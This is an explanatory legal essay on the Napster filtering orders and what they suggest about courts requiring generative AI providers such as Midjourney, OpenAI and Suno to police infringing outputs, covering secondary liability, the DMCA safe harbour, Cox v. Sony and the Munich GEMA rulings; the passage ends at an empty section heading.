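# Napster's failed filtering order and the duty to police AI-generated content

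## What Napster was, and how an AI generator differs from it

Napster was a service that let people swap music files over the internet. Greene recounts in *Reconciling Napster with the Sony Decision and Recent Amendments to Copyright Law* that from October 1999 to March 2001 its users could take as much music as they liked for free. Record companies sued, and in March 2001 a US federal court ordered Napster to search its list of shared files and block the songs that the companies had identified. Napster blocked many of them but never satisfied the judge, who in July 2001 ordered it to keep its file transfers switched off. A similar dispute has since arisen over generative AI, software that produces text, pictures, music or video on request. Film studios are suing the companies behind two such services, Midjourney and Hailuo AI, over pictures and videos of the studios' characters.

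Both disputes raise the question of whether a court can order a provider to stop material that the provider cannot reliably recognise. The difficulty was already clear in February 2001, when an appeals court decided that Napster had to police its system. In comments that Harvard Law School (2001) published that day, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain read the ruling as requiring Napster to look actively for infringing files, even though the policing "won't be perfect". Nobody had yet settled how imperfect it could be, and Zittrain expected much argument about the rules.

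### How Napster worked

Shawn Fanning, a college student, devised Napster to help a roommate swap music. Trial judge Marilyn Hall Patel described how it worked in May 2000, in the Northern District of California's *A & M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc* (2000). A new user downloaded a program called MusicShare and chose a user name and password; Napster did not ask for a real name or address. The user then put some MP3 files in a folder on their own computer. (The MP3 format compresses a CD track enough to send it quickly over the internet, with some loss of sound quality.) When the user logged on, MusicShare sent the names of those files to one of about 150 servers that Napster ran, while the files stayed on the user's computer.

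The server added the file names to the index, Napster's central, searchable list of the files its connected users were offering. The index changed constantly because it listed a user's files only while that user was logged on.

To find a song, a user typed its title or the artist's name. The server compared those words with the file names in its part of the index and sent back the names that contained them, without looking inside any file. MusicShare checked that each file was an MP3, but that check could not tell one song from another. Users named the files themselves, so a name could be misspelled or describe the wrong song. But the names had to match the music at least roughly, or nobody could have found anything, as the Ninth Circuit observed in *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001).

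Once the user had picked a file, the server gave the user's computer the internet address of the computer that held it. The recording then travelled directly between the two computers, without passing through Napster's servers. Engineers call this arrangement peer-to-peer.

Napster hosted only an index, so it had no recordings to delete. If a record company complained about a song, Napster could remove a file name from the index or block a user, but the recording would remain on that user's hard drive and probably on many others.

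When a download broke off, MusicShare could send the servers the file's hash, a short code computed from its exact bytes, and look for another copy with the same hash. Napster could therefore match identical files even if their owners had named them differently. But a hash changes if any byte changes, so if two people convert the same CD with different settings, the hashes of their files won't match.

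All this happened on a large scale. In August 2000 Patel gave the findings behind the first order against the company, in a second opinion that also bears the name Northern District of California's *A & M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc* (2000). By Napster's own account its users shared about 10,000 files a second, and its internal documents forecast 75 million users by the end of the year. The record companies had hired a Stanford statistician, Ingram Olkin, to find out what those users were downloading. Olkin's team drew a sample of 1,150 files:

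- 1,002 belonged to the record companies or to other copyright holders.
- 37 more were probably under copyright and shared without permission.
- 3 were clearly on offer without any objection from the owner.
- 108 had too little information attached for Olkin to decide.

Olkin was the plaintiffs' expert, but the general picture was hardly in doubt, since several Napster executives admitted believing that many of the files were under copyright. The last figure is the most relevant to a duty to filter, because researchers preparing evidence for a lawsuit could not classify about one in eleven files, even though they had barely a thousand to get through.

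### The lawsuit in dates

A&M Records and seventeen other record companies sued Napster on December 6, 1999, in the federal trial court for northern California. On July 26, 2000, Judge Patel barred Napster from helping anyone copy the companies' music, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended this first injunction while it considered Napster's appeal. On February 12, 2001, the Ninth Circuit ruled that the companies should have a narrower injunction. Patel issued this modified injunction on March 5, 2001, requiring Napster to block the songs that the companies had notified it about. In July 2001, after Napster had turned off its file transfers to install a new filter, Patel ordered the company to keep them off until the filter worked well enough. Napster appealed again and lost on March 25, 2002, in a second Ninth Circuit ruling, also titled *A&M Records,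 Inc. v. Napster, Inc.*

### Injunctions and the three kinds of liability

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and a court can punish a party that disobeys. The injunctions against Napster were preliminary. Patel issued them before any trial, to prevent harm while the case went on. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction had to show either that it would probably succeed at trial and might suffer irreparable harm, or that the case raised serious questions and the balance of hardships tipped in its favor. The court treated these as two points on a sliding scale, so a plaintiff with a stronger case had to show less harm. The plaintiff also had to post a bond, which Patel set at $5 million, to compensate Napster if the injunction turned out to be a mistake.

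When the judges wrote about Napster's responsibility for its users' copying, they were therefore deciding, from evidence gathered early in the case, what the record companies would probably prove.

Copyright gives the owner of a song, film or picture the exclusive right to copy, adapt, perform and distribute it. A person or company can be liable in three ways for violating those rights.

**Direct infringement** is copying, distributing or displaying a protected work oneself without permission. A trader who burns copies of an album and sells them at a flea market infringes directly. The courts found that most of Napster's users did too, violating the right of distribution when they offered songs and the right of reproduction when they downloaded them.

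**Contributory liability** is liability for helping or encouraging someone else's infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) gives the example of an advertising agency that knowingly advertised infringing works. In Napster's day, lower courts held defendants liable if they knew of the infringement and contributed materially to it. The Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine considerably in March 2026, in a case about the internet provider Cox.

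**Vicarious liability** falls on someone who can supervise another's infringement and profits directly from it, even without knowing about the particular infringement. The usual example is the owner of a dance hall where a band plays songs without permission. A landlord who merely collects rent is generally not liable. CALI's *Indirect Infringement*, a chapter of a copyright casebook, directs students to this contrast. Much of the argument about online services is about whether they are more like the dance hall owner or the landlord.

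The record companies accused Napster only of contributory and vicarious infringement. They did not claim that Napster itself had copied songs, which would have been hard to argue given how the system worked. They therefore had to show that Napster's users infringed, because nobody can be liable for helping an infringement that never took place.

### Prompts, models, training and outputs

A user of a generative AI service types a request, called a prompt, and the service returns an output, which may be a paragraph, a picture, a song or a video clip. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney over such outputs in June 2025. *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) quotes one prompt from their complaint, "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie". Chewbacca is the tall, furry co-pilot in the *Star Wars* films.

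The model is the part of the service that turns a prompt into an output. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that applies them. The parameters are set by training. To train an image model, the developer's computers go through a huge collection of captioned pictures, measure how far the model's attempts differ from the real pictures, adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this many times. The model can then produce a picture for a prompt that appeared nowhere in the collection.

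A trained model does not contain a folder of film stills that someone could search or empty. But it can retain some of its training material closely enough to reproduce it, which researchers call memorisation. It can also learn a famous character's general appearance from thousands of different pictures and draw the character in scenes that no film contains.

Copyright owners can object to the training, to the outputs, or to both. The studios objected to both in their case against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind Hailuo AI, and Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) reports that the judge allowed both claims to proceed. Most earlier lawsuits had concentrated on training. According to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025), the studios instead aimed mainly at the pictures and videos that users obtain. A filtering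 duty like Napster's would apply to the outputs a service delivers to users, and would leave open whether the developer was entitled to train on the films.

### Indexing and generating

Napster's users shared files that already existed. Whatever a file was named, it contained a particular recording, and a listener could usually identify it. An AI model makes a new item each time, so there may be no original that the item matches exactly. Somebody has to judge whether the new item takes enough protected expression from an older work to infringe, which US lawyers call substantial similarity. For example, a picture of a furry giant flying a spaceship may depict Chewbacca, make a joke about him, or show an unrelated character.

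Even a perfect likeness of a character does not always establish infringement. Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs Midjourney takes its next steps as Midjourney responds* (2025) summarises the company's reply to the studios, which is that it cannot know which users are infringing and that people can have legitimate reasons to make images of characters from popular culture. Midjourney has an obvious interest in saying this, but some parody and commentary is legitimate, and the picture alone may not show what the user wants it for.

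A second difference is that nobody can list a model's outputs in advance. Napster's index held the names of the files on offer at any moment, so a record company could search it like any other user, see which file names matched a song, and pass those names to Napster. A model's output does not exist until someone requests it. Ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10<sup>40</sup> different sequences, and although most are gibberish, there are still far too many sensible ones to try. Image models also commonly start from random noise, so the same prompt produces a different picture each time.

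According to Graphic Policy, Midjourney has nevertheless argued that the studios should have sent it the web addresses of specific infringing images. They could have done so under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 statute that protects online services that remove material after a complaint. This procedure is workable for images that subscribers have already made and displayed, and it is close to what Napster could do with a file name. It cannot cover images that have not yet been generated, because they have no addresses. To have those blocked, the studios would have to identify them in some other way, such as by naming the character.

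Midjourney's own computers also make the picture, whereas Napster's servers put two users in touch and never handled the recording. The studios rely heavily on this difference. In the *Disney v. Midjourney Joint Rule 26f Report* (2025), a planning document that the parties filed with the court, they accuse the company of "blaming its subscribers for Midjourney's own conduct". They point to the service's video feature, where a subscriber asks Midjourney to "animate" an image and the service adds the motion and generates the clip. If the studios are right, the company infringes directly, and they need not prove that it is responsible for anyone else's infringement.

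Midjourney, by contrast, told the judge in July 2026 that an online provider is not contributorily liable merely because some of its users exploit the service to infringe, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reports that in the MiniMax case, a federal judge in California let claims of both direct and secondary (contributory and vicarious) infringement go ahead in May 2026. That decision established that the studios' allegations were plausible, but did not settle who legally makes the copy.

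An AI company that runs its own model can also inspect each item much more closely than Napster could. Napster saw a file name typed by a stranger, while the AI company receives the whole prompt and has the finished output before the user does. But the company is less able than Napster was to say in advance what all the items might be.

A developer loses this advantage when it releases an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, because anyone can run and alter the model on their own computer. The developer cannot see these users' prompts or outputs, and it has no index to search.

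## Finding a legal ground for a duty to police

A court cannot order a company to police its service just because people misuse it. Whoever wants the order must first show that the company is probably liable, either for infringing copyright itself or for its part in its users' infringement. The record companies argued that Napster was liable for its part in its users' infringement, and the Ninth Circuit accepted both of their theories, contributory and vicarious liability. The Supreme Court has since narrowed contributory liability so much that at least two copyright owners have dropped it from cases against AI developers. A Munich court has held two AI companies liable for making the copies themselves.

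### Knowledge and supervision in the 2001 ruling

In 2001, contributory liability still required knowledge of the infringement and a material contribution to it. Napster clearly contributed, since its users could hardly have found each other's files without its index. Its knowledge was harder to establish. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court had held that the maker of the Betamax video recorder was not liable for selling a machine that some buyers might use to infringe, because the machine had substantial lawful uses. Napster argued that this decision protected it too.

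The Ninth Circuit accepted part of the argument. It would not assume that Napster knew of infringement merely because people could use file sharing to infringe, and it criticised Judge Patel for considering only what users were doing at the time and not what they might lawfully do later. But Napster, unlike Sony, had received specific information about infringement. The Recording Industry Association of America had notified it of more than 12,000 infringing files. Napster said it had removed the users who offered them, but the same songs were still available. Its co-founder Sean Parker had also written that Napster needed to "remain ignorant of users' real names and IP addresses" because those users were exchanging pirated music.

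The court concluded from this that an operator contributes to infringement if it learns of specific infringing material on its system and leaves it there. Merely running a system that lets people exchange copyrighted material does not make an operator liable if it has no such information.

The Betamax decision was no defence to vicarious liability, which depended on profit and supervision. The court found that Napster had a direct financial interest because its future revenue depended on attracting more users, and free music attracted them. On supervision, the court relied on Napster's website, where the company reserved the right to close any account for any reason. The court held that a company with such a right must exercise it "to its fullest extent".

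Taken alone, that would have been an enormous duty. The court limited it by comparing Napster to the operator of a swap meet, a kind of flea market, where traders had sold counterfeit recordings. That operator was responsible for the premises it patrolled. Napster's premises were the index. Napster could search the file names and shut out the users behind them, but it could not examine recordings on other people's computers, so its power to police was "cabined by the system's current architecture". Patel's first injunction had made Napster responsible for preventing every unauthorised copy, and the Ninth Circuit told her to narrow it. (Napster relied on the architecture limit again in its 2002 appeal, and lost.)

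Knowledge of particular files justifies an order to remove them, but an order to search for others requires the power to supervise. Napster's duty to police therefore came from vicarious liability, which matters a good deal for what the Supreme Court did later.

Napster also objected that an order to block files would violate its freedom to publish a directory and its users' freedom to exchange information. The court replied that copyright law already accommodates free speech through fair use, the US rule that permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism. It found that Napster's users did not qualify. Napster asked to pay a compulsory royalty instead of blocking files, but the court called this an "easy out" because it would have forced the record companies to do business with a company profiting from the infringement.

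### Google and the images it could not recognise

Six years later, in *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), the same court refused to hold Google to a similar standard. Perfect 10, which sold access to photographs of nude models, sued Google and Amazon, complaining that other websites had copied its pictures and that Google's image search led people to them. The Ninth Circuit held that Google was probably not vicariously liable. Google could not stop the other websites from infringing, since a picture stayed online even if Google removed the link. It also had no practical way to find the infringements, because its software could not compare every picture on the web with every copyrighted picture. Napster, by contrast, ran a closed system with registered users, and it could throw them out.

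Google's inability to recognise infringing images thus counted in its favor. An AI provider that runs its own model could not easily borrow the whole argument, because it can compare each picture with a library of reference images before delivering it and withhold any that infringe. The point about recognition may still help where the dispute is about a loose resemblance that no software judges reliably. Even there, Napster is an awkward precedent for the provider, because the court required Napster to search for infringing files even though it had only misspelled file names to go on.

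### The safe harbour in section 512

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act partly protects online services from copyright claims. This protection, called a safe harbour, is in section 512 of the copyright statute and covers four activities: passing data along, making temporary copies to speed up a network, storing material for users, and pointing users to material elsewhere, as a search engine does. A service that qualifies owes no damages. To qualify, it must, among other things, have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts in appropriate circumstances. If it stores or links to material, it must also remove infringing items after a proper complaint.

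Section 512(m) adds that a service need not monitor its users or look for infringement to keep the safe harbour. This provision only concerns who qualifies, though it is sometimes mistaken for a ban on general monitoring, and it does not help a company outside the safe harbour. For a company inside, section 512(j) is probably more useful. It limits the injunctions a court can issue, mostly to orders such as closing a particular subscriber's account or blocking specified material at a particular online location. An order to screen everything for thousands of songs would be hard to fit within those limits.

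Napster claimed the safe harbour twice. In May 2000 it argued that the protection for passing data along covered its entire system. Judge Patel refused to grant judgment on that ground in *DMCA Ruling* (2000), because the recordings travelled between users' computers without going through Napster's system. Napster then claimed the protection for search tools. The Ninth Circuit doubted whether Napster was that kind of service and whether it had adopted a compliance policy in time, but left both questions for a trial that never took place.

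AI providers face a different difficulty, because the protection for storage applies to material that a service stores "at the direction of a user". That fits a photograph that a subscriber uploads, and it may fit a gallery where subscribers display finished pictures, but it fits the making of a picture much less well. The provider can reply that the subscriber ordered the picture and chose to keep it, so the company only stored it on request. But the copyright owner objects mainly to what happened earlier, when the provider's model produced the picture from its own parameters.

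A German court has already rejected the European equivalent of this defence. The case concerned Suno, a US company whose AI model generates songs. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the court held in July 2026 that the songs were Suno's own information, so the protection for companies that host other people's information did not apply. American judges need not follow the ruling, but its reasoning is easy to apply to a statute that protects storage for users.

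### Cox v. Sony

The safe harbour matters only to a company that would otherwise be liable. In March 2026 the Supreme Court decided that many internet companies would not be liable, at least for contributory infringement.

The case was about Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Sony and other music companies had hired a firm, MarkMonitor, to detect people sharing their songs. Over roughly two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection that someone had used to infringe. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, Cox warned a subscriber after the second notice, suspended the connection after further ones, and considered ending the service after thirteen. Cox said this system stopped 98% of the infringement identified to it. Sony pointed out that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that time, but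 hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

A jury found Cox liable on both theories and awarded $1 billion. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighboring states, upheld only the contributory part, on the ground that Cox had kept supplying a service to people it knew were infringing. All nine justices of the Supreme Court voted to reverse. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service to infringe, and that a copyright owner can prove this intention in just two ways:

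- The provider **induced** infringement by actively encouraging it. The model is the *Grokster* case of 2005, in which software companies had promoted their programs as tools for copying music and films.
- The provider supplied a service **tailored to infringement**, meaning one without substantial or commercially significant lawful uses.

Cox had done neither. It had discouraged infringement, however feebly, and internet access has many lawful uses. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it was no longer enough to make a provider liable. Sony objected that this would make the safe harbour pointless, since Congress must have assumed that providers who tolerated repeat infringers could be liable. Thomas answered that the safe harbour creates defences and does not make anyone liable. Hayes and Dunn advise in *Knew It But Didn't Stop It* that the safe harbour remains in place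 after the decision.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had unnecessarily ruled out other grounds of liability. She would have asked whether Cox had aided and abetted its subscribers. Aiding and abetting also requires intention, but a court can sometimes infer it from what the defendant knew. Cox did not know enough, because a notice identified a connection, and anyone in the household or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password might have been using it. Some of the connections belonged to smaller internet companies with thousands of customers of their own.

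An AI company would fare worse under that test, because it knows which account sent a prompt, what the prompt contained and what the model produced. But only two justices supported the test.

### What Cox leaves of Napster's duty

Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, writes that the majority "seemingly rejected" knowledge plus material contribution, the standard used in the Napster case. If the record companies sued Napster today, their 12,000 notices would prove much less than they did in 2001. The companies would also have trouble showing that the service was tailored to infringement, since the Ninth Circuit had faulted Patel for dismissing its potential lawful uses. Napster might well lose again, but for promoting its site with screenshots that listed infringing files rather than for ignoring complaints. The screenshots look like inducement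 and would probably be the companies' best evidence.

The Supreme Court took up only the contributory claim and did not rule on vicarious liability. The Fourth Circuit had already rejected the vicarious claim because Cox gained no direct financial benefit from its subscribers' infringement. The Ninth Circuit's holding on supervision therefore still stands in California, where the studios are suing Midjourney and MiniMax. Oddly, *Cox* removed most of the basis for the lighter duty to take down what copyright owners report, but left the basis for the heavier duty to search for infringement.

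An AI service seems to meet the supervision test more clearly than Napster did. It can close accounts, and its architecture allows it to read prompts and inspect outputs. If it already blocks images of nudity or gore, it has shown that it can police its service, much as Patel found that Napster had when it boasted of better methods for blocking users. Whether it meets the financial test is less clear. Subscribers usually pay the same fee whether they generate pictures of Chewbacca or a dog, so a provider can cite the Fourth Circuit's decision to argue that the fee is for the service and not for the infringement. The studios can respond with the Ninth Circuit's test in *Napster*, which depends on whether infringing material draws customers, but they would need evidence about why people subscribe.

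### AI cases after Cox

Copyright owners quickly revised their claims after *Cox*. The New York Times had accused OpenAI of contributing to infringement by ChatGPT's users, but dropped that claim after OpenAI asked for judgment on it, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI*. The music publisher Concord had already dropped its secondary claims against Anthropic. The Times did ask to bring a new contributory claim against Microsoft, alleging that the company had designed a computing platform specifically to train OpenAI's models and had supplied copyrighted articles for the purpose. The Times is trying to present the platform as tailored to infringement, and the claim does not concern what ChatGPT's users type.

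The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) describes two other cases that survived early motions to dismiss, a stage at which the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, authors complained about a toolkit that NVIDIA supplies for building language models. It allegedly included scripts, or small programs, for downloading The Pile, a dataset that contained pirated copies of their books. NVIDIA said the toolkit, like Cox's internet service, had many lawful uses. The judge looked at the scripts alone and found it plausible that they had no lawful use.

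Dividing up a product this way could help copyright owners elsewhere. A general image generator clearly has lawful uses, but a preset button for generating pictures of a particular film character might not. The natural remedy would be an order to remove the button, which is far simpler than policing millions of prompts.

In *Grecco v. Twitter*, a photographer had sent more than 100 takedown notices about pictures on the site and said that Twitter had ignored them all. The judge let every copyright claim proceed and distinguished *Cox* in a footnote, because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. Frankfurt Kurnit infer that *Cox* does not protect a company that is wilfully blind to specific infringements. That may be right, but it is hard to reconcile with Thomas's opinion, which rejected liability based only on knowledge and insufficient action, and doing nothing is the extreme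 case of insufficient action. If the judge's distinction survives on appeal, companies that make no effort to discourage infringement will still owe a version of Napster's duty to remove works they have been notified about.

The studios' secondary claims against MiniMax also survived this early stage. In its July motion for judgment, Midjourney reads *Cox* fairly on contributory liability, and the obvious evidence against the motion would be advertising built on the studios' characters. The motion helps Midjourney much less if the company made the pictures itself.

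### Direct liability in Munich

Direct infringement does not depend on what a provider knew about its users or whether it could supervise them. The Munich Regional Court has issued the fullest decisions against AI companies for direct infringement, in two cases brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers.

The first, against OpenAI, concerned the lyrics of nine German songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos". According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, GEMA had entered simple prompts, such as a request for a song's chorus, and ChatGPT returned the words exactly or with slight changes. OpenAI replied that its model only strings together likely words and does not always give the same answer. In November 2025 the court found that the model nevertheless contained the lyrics, since a short prompt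 could make it output them. It held that OpenAI had copied them twice, once in the model's parameters and again in the answers.

The court held OpenAI responsible for the answers because it controlled the process that produced them. A user could take over that control by "provoking" an output, but not by making a simple request. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics, to disclose how much it had used them and what it had earned, and to pay damages. Each violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000, or imprisonment. OpenAI's appeal was still pending on August 19, 2026, according to Simmons &amp; Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

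The court decided the second case, against Suno, on July 31, 2026. It concerned the music of six well-known songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". GEMA's staff and lawyers had entered each song's lyrics, its title and a musical style, without specifying a melody, harmony or rhythm. They repeated each prompt until Suno produced something close to the original. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that this took 176 attempts for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 for "Big in Japan", and between 4 and 14 for each of the other four.

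Suno argued that GEMA had in effect made the copies itself, by refining its prompts until the model could produce little else. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) reports that the court disagreed, because Suno had chosen the training data, trained the model and caused the memorisation, so the model rather than the prompt determined the music. Typing the same words 176 times added no musical instructions. But the repetition did defeat one of GEMA's claims. German law gives authors a right over making works available at a time of the user's choosing, and the court did not think users could choose the time if they might have to enter a prompt 176 times. GEMA succeeded instead under a broader right of communication to the public.

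Both orders cover more than what users see. OpenAI must not reproduce the nine lyrics in its model or in its answers. Suno must not store the six works in its model's parameters, offer a model containing them in Germany, or use them for training in the United States. A perfect output filter would keep the lyrics and melodies from users but leave them in the model, so it would satisfy only part of either order. The reasoning that a model contains the works is the most contested. In November 2025 the High Court of England and Wales found that the parameters of Stable Diffusion, an image model, did not contain copies of its training pictures, as PPC Land notes. The Suno judgment was open to appeal.

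In *Perfect 10*, the Ninth Circuit treated Google's inability to recognise infringing pictures as a reason not to hold it responsible for them. The Munich court treated technical difficulty differently. Suno relied on a German exception that permits some copying for data analysis, but the court said the exception does not cover training on copyrighted works if developers cannot yet prevent memorisation. An inability to stop its model from retaining songs would therefore have been a reason for Suno to get permission before training.

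### Who makes the copy

The best argument for the providers is that a general-purpose model makes nothing until somebody asks. The user chooses the subject, rejects versions that are not close enough, and decides whether to keep the result private or sell it. American courts have often treated the person who operates a machine as the one who makes the copy. In 2008 a federal appeals court in New York held that Cablevision's customers made the recordings when they pressed a button to record programs on equipment at the cable company's premises, although the company owned and maintained the machines. Providers can argue that a subscriber who types "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie" likewise makes the resulting image, since the prompt makes it fairly clear what the subscriber wants.

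The copyright owners' best answer is that a recorder or a photocopier needs an original and adds nothing to it. Someone using a photocopier brings the page to be copied, while a Midjourney subscriber brings only four words. The fur, the face and the belt across the chest come from a model that the company trained on material it chose, and the company charges for the result. On this view, the service resembles a shop that paints pictures to order, and the shop is the painter even if the customer asked for something it should have refused.

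For short prompts that name a work or character, the copyright owners seem to have the stronger argument. The providers' case grows stronger as the user contributes more, for instance by uploading a film still and asking for small changes, or by describing a costume over many rounds of correction. The Munich court drew roughly the same distinction between simple and provoked outputs, but "provoked" is vague, and many people would count 176 attempts as provocation. Morrison Foerster expects that point to be a focus of Suno's appeal.

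The European Union's highest court is considering a related question. A Hungarian publisher, Like Company, sued Google because its Gemini chatbot summarised an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini can fetch web pages while answering, so an article may reach the user without having been in the model's training data. According to the text IE-Forum published, the Hungarian judges asked the EU court whether the chatbot's provider is the one who reproduces an article when a user's instruction refers to it.

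Szpunar (2026) advised the court on November 3, 2026, in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*. An advocate general's opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Szpunar thought a chatbot is allowed to repeat the facts in an article, but may infringe if it gets around a paywall or copies the article's way of telling the story so closely that nobody needs the original. The dolphin summary probably did neither, and it included details of a special pool that the article did not mention.

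Szpunar's answer about responsibility matters more for filtering. The provider is liable if such use is part of its business model or if it failed to take suitable measures to prevent it, according to Закон і Бізнес's *Чатботи зі штучним інтелектом можуть порушувати права видавців преси* (2026), a Ukrainian report of the court's announcement. The second condition comes close to a duty to police, because a provider that did not build its business on such copying would have a reason to install a reasonable filter, which could be its defence. Careful filtering counts for less under the Munich court's approach, because a provider that still delivers the lyrics has copied them.

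Direct liability also removes the protection that Napster got from its architecture. The Ninth Circuit limited Napster's duty because Napster was liable for its users' conduct and could control that conduct only as far as its system allowed. If a company makes the copies itself, a court can simply order it to stop. The company may use a filter to comply, and the judge may consider what is feasible when drafting the order, but the company's liability does not depend on what the filter can catch.

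### Giving up control

A drawback of basing liability on control is that a company can avoid liability by giving up control. Napster had to police its central index because it controlled it. Its successors, including Grokster, distributed software that searched users' computers without a central index that the company controlled. In 2004 the Ninth Circuit held that these companies could not supervise their users and were not liable for their users' infringement. The Supreme Court overturned that decision a year later because of evidence that the companies had induced infringement, and did not decide whether the design alone would have protected them.

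Sotomayor made a related complaint about *Cox*. She wrote that under the majority's rule, an internet provider can sell a connection to every infringer who wants one "without lifting a finger to prevent infringement", and that Cox was free to abandon its existing warnings and suspensions. Thomas counted the warnings as evidence that Cox had not encouraged infringement, but a company that never advertises piracy hardly needs that evidence.

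An AI developer gives up control most completely by releasing an open-weight model. The vicarious liability claim then largely disappears, leaving filtering to whoever runs the model. Keeping the model private but no longer recording what users do with it would weaken the claim less, because the Ninth Circuit considered what Napster could have done with its index as well as what it did.

Developers often have a commercial reason not to publish their models, since a company that charges a monthly fee needs to keep the model on its own computers. And if the Munich court is right that a model can contain copies of songs, publishing the model does not avoid liability. The developer would be distributing the songs along with the parameters and could not filter them afterward.

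## Specifying what must be blocked and who must identify it

Once a court has legal grounds to make a company police its service, it must specify what the company has to block. Judge Patel could have given Napster a list of files or a list of songs. A list of files would have been easy to follow but almost useless, because a file left the index when its owner logged off, and the next user might offer the same song under another name. A list of songs would cover every copy, but someone would have to work out which files contained those songs. Patel divided that work between Napster and the copyright owners, and the two sides argued over the division for the next seven weeks.

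### The terms of the modified injunction

Napster faced five lawsuits, and Patel issued a nearly identical injunction in each. The version for the band Metallica and the rapper Dr. Dre, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Metallica v. Napster, Inc* (2001), required the owners to send Napster four things for each work:

- its title
- the name of the composer or the featured recording artist
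- the name of at least one file on Napster that contained it
- a certificate that they owned or controlled the rights.

Napster then had three business days to act. It had to keep the named files out of the index. It also had to check all users' file names as they logged on, before adding them to the index, and stop anyone from sharing the song. This second duty was much larger, since a single file name made Napster responsible for every other copy. The file name was only evidence that somebody was sharing the song, and Napster had to block the song itself.

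Both sides had to use "reasonable measures" to find variations in file names and in the spelling of titles and artists' names. If a file looked like a variation of a work that its owner had identified to Napster, they had to find out what the file actually was.

Patel thought that relief "would be illusory" if the owners had to name every file, so she made Napster do most of the searching. Napster could more easily compare its index with the owners' lists, and she ruled that the results would give it the knowledge of specific files that the Ninth Circuit required. Read alone, this passage suggested that a list of songs was enough.

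The owners could not name a file for a song they had not yet released, so they could send the artist, title and release date instead. They could do this only if the artist's popularity and earlier presence on Napster made infringement substantially likely. Napster then had to block the song from the first infringing file onward. Otherwise, Patel wrote, users would get "a free ride" while the owners looked for a file and Napster set up its screen.

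Napster also had to report on its compliance within five business days of the order and of each new notice. If it thought its system could not do what the order required, it could ask for a hearing, but the order stayed in force in the meantime.

### The dispute over file names

The record companies sent their first notices under the order late on Friday, March 9. In its compliance report of March 12, Napster (2001) complained that Sony had listed 91,000 songs but supplied file names for only about half. For the others, the database had "NULL" in place of a file name.

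The lists soon grew. According to Computerworld's *RIAA blasts Napster for violating court order*, the companies told Patel on March 27 that they and their trade association, the RIAA, had put 2,400 hours into preparing 8,001,913 file names for 328,074 works, or about 24 per work. They had also given Napster a list of 675,000 songs to block, whether or not they had found them on the service. In its report of April 3, Napster (2001) gave a similar figure of about 660,000 artist-title pairs, more than half without a file name. The two sides roughly agreed on what the companies had sent but disagreed about whether it was enough.

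The companies accepted that contributory liability required them to notify Napster of infringing files. But vicarious liability did not depend on knowledge, so they thought Napster still had to search for everything on their lists. Their reading was logical, but the Ninth Circuit had put the burden of notice on them without distinguishing between the two theories. Napster also pointed out that Patel had said it was difficult for the owners to identify "all" infringing files, which did not excuse them from identifying any.

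Napster also objected on practical grounds, because the Harry Fox Agency, which licenses songs for music publishers, apparently expected it to search for 2.5 million titles. Another group of owners, led by the songwriters Jerry Leiber and Mike Stoller, had looked for some 26,000 compositions and found file names for only 6,000. If those results were typical, much of a full catalogue would have been absent from Napster at any given time. Matt Oppenheim of the RIAA nevertheless asserted that all the 675,000 works were "still readily available", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Napster Compliance Under Fire*. His claim is hard to reconcile with the companies having found files for fewer than half of those works, unless they had not finished looking.

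Patel decided the question in Napster's favor on April 27. An Associated Press story, News On 6's *Judge* (2001), reports that she thought the companies had misread the appeals court and had to identify at least one infringing file before Napster needed to block a song. She invited them to ask the Ninth Circuit if they disagreed. They did, and in March 2002 the court upheld the file-name requirement. It also rejected Napster's complaint that the duty to police was too vague. American procedural rules require an injunction to describe what it forbids in reasonable detail, and the court thought that an order to search an index for works the companies had given notice of met that standard.

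The requirement substantially reduced how much Napster had to block. By its own count, Napster had entered 311,504 artist-title pairs by early April, close to the number of works with file names but less than half of the companies' full list.

### Wrong names and wrongful blocks

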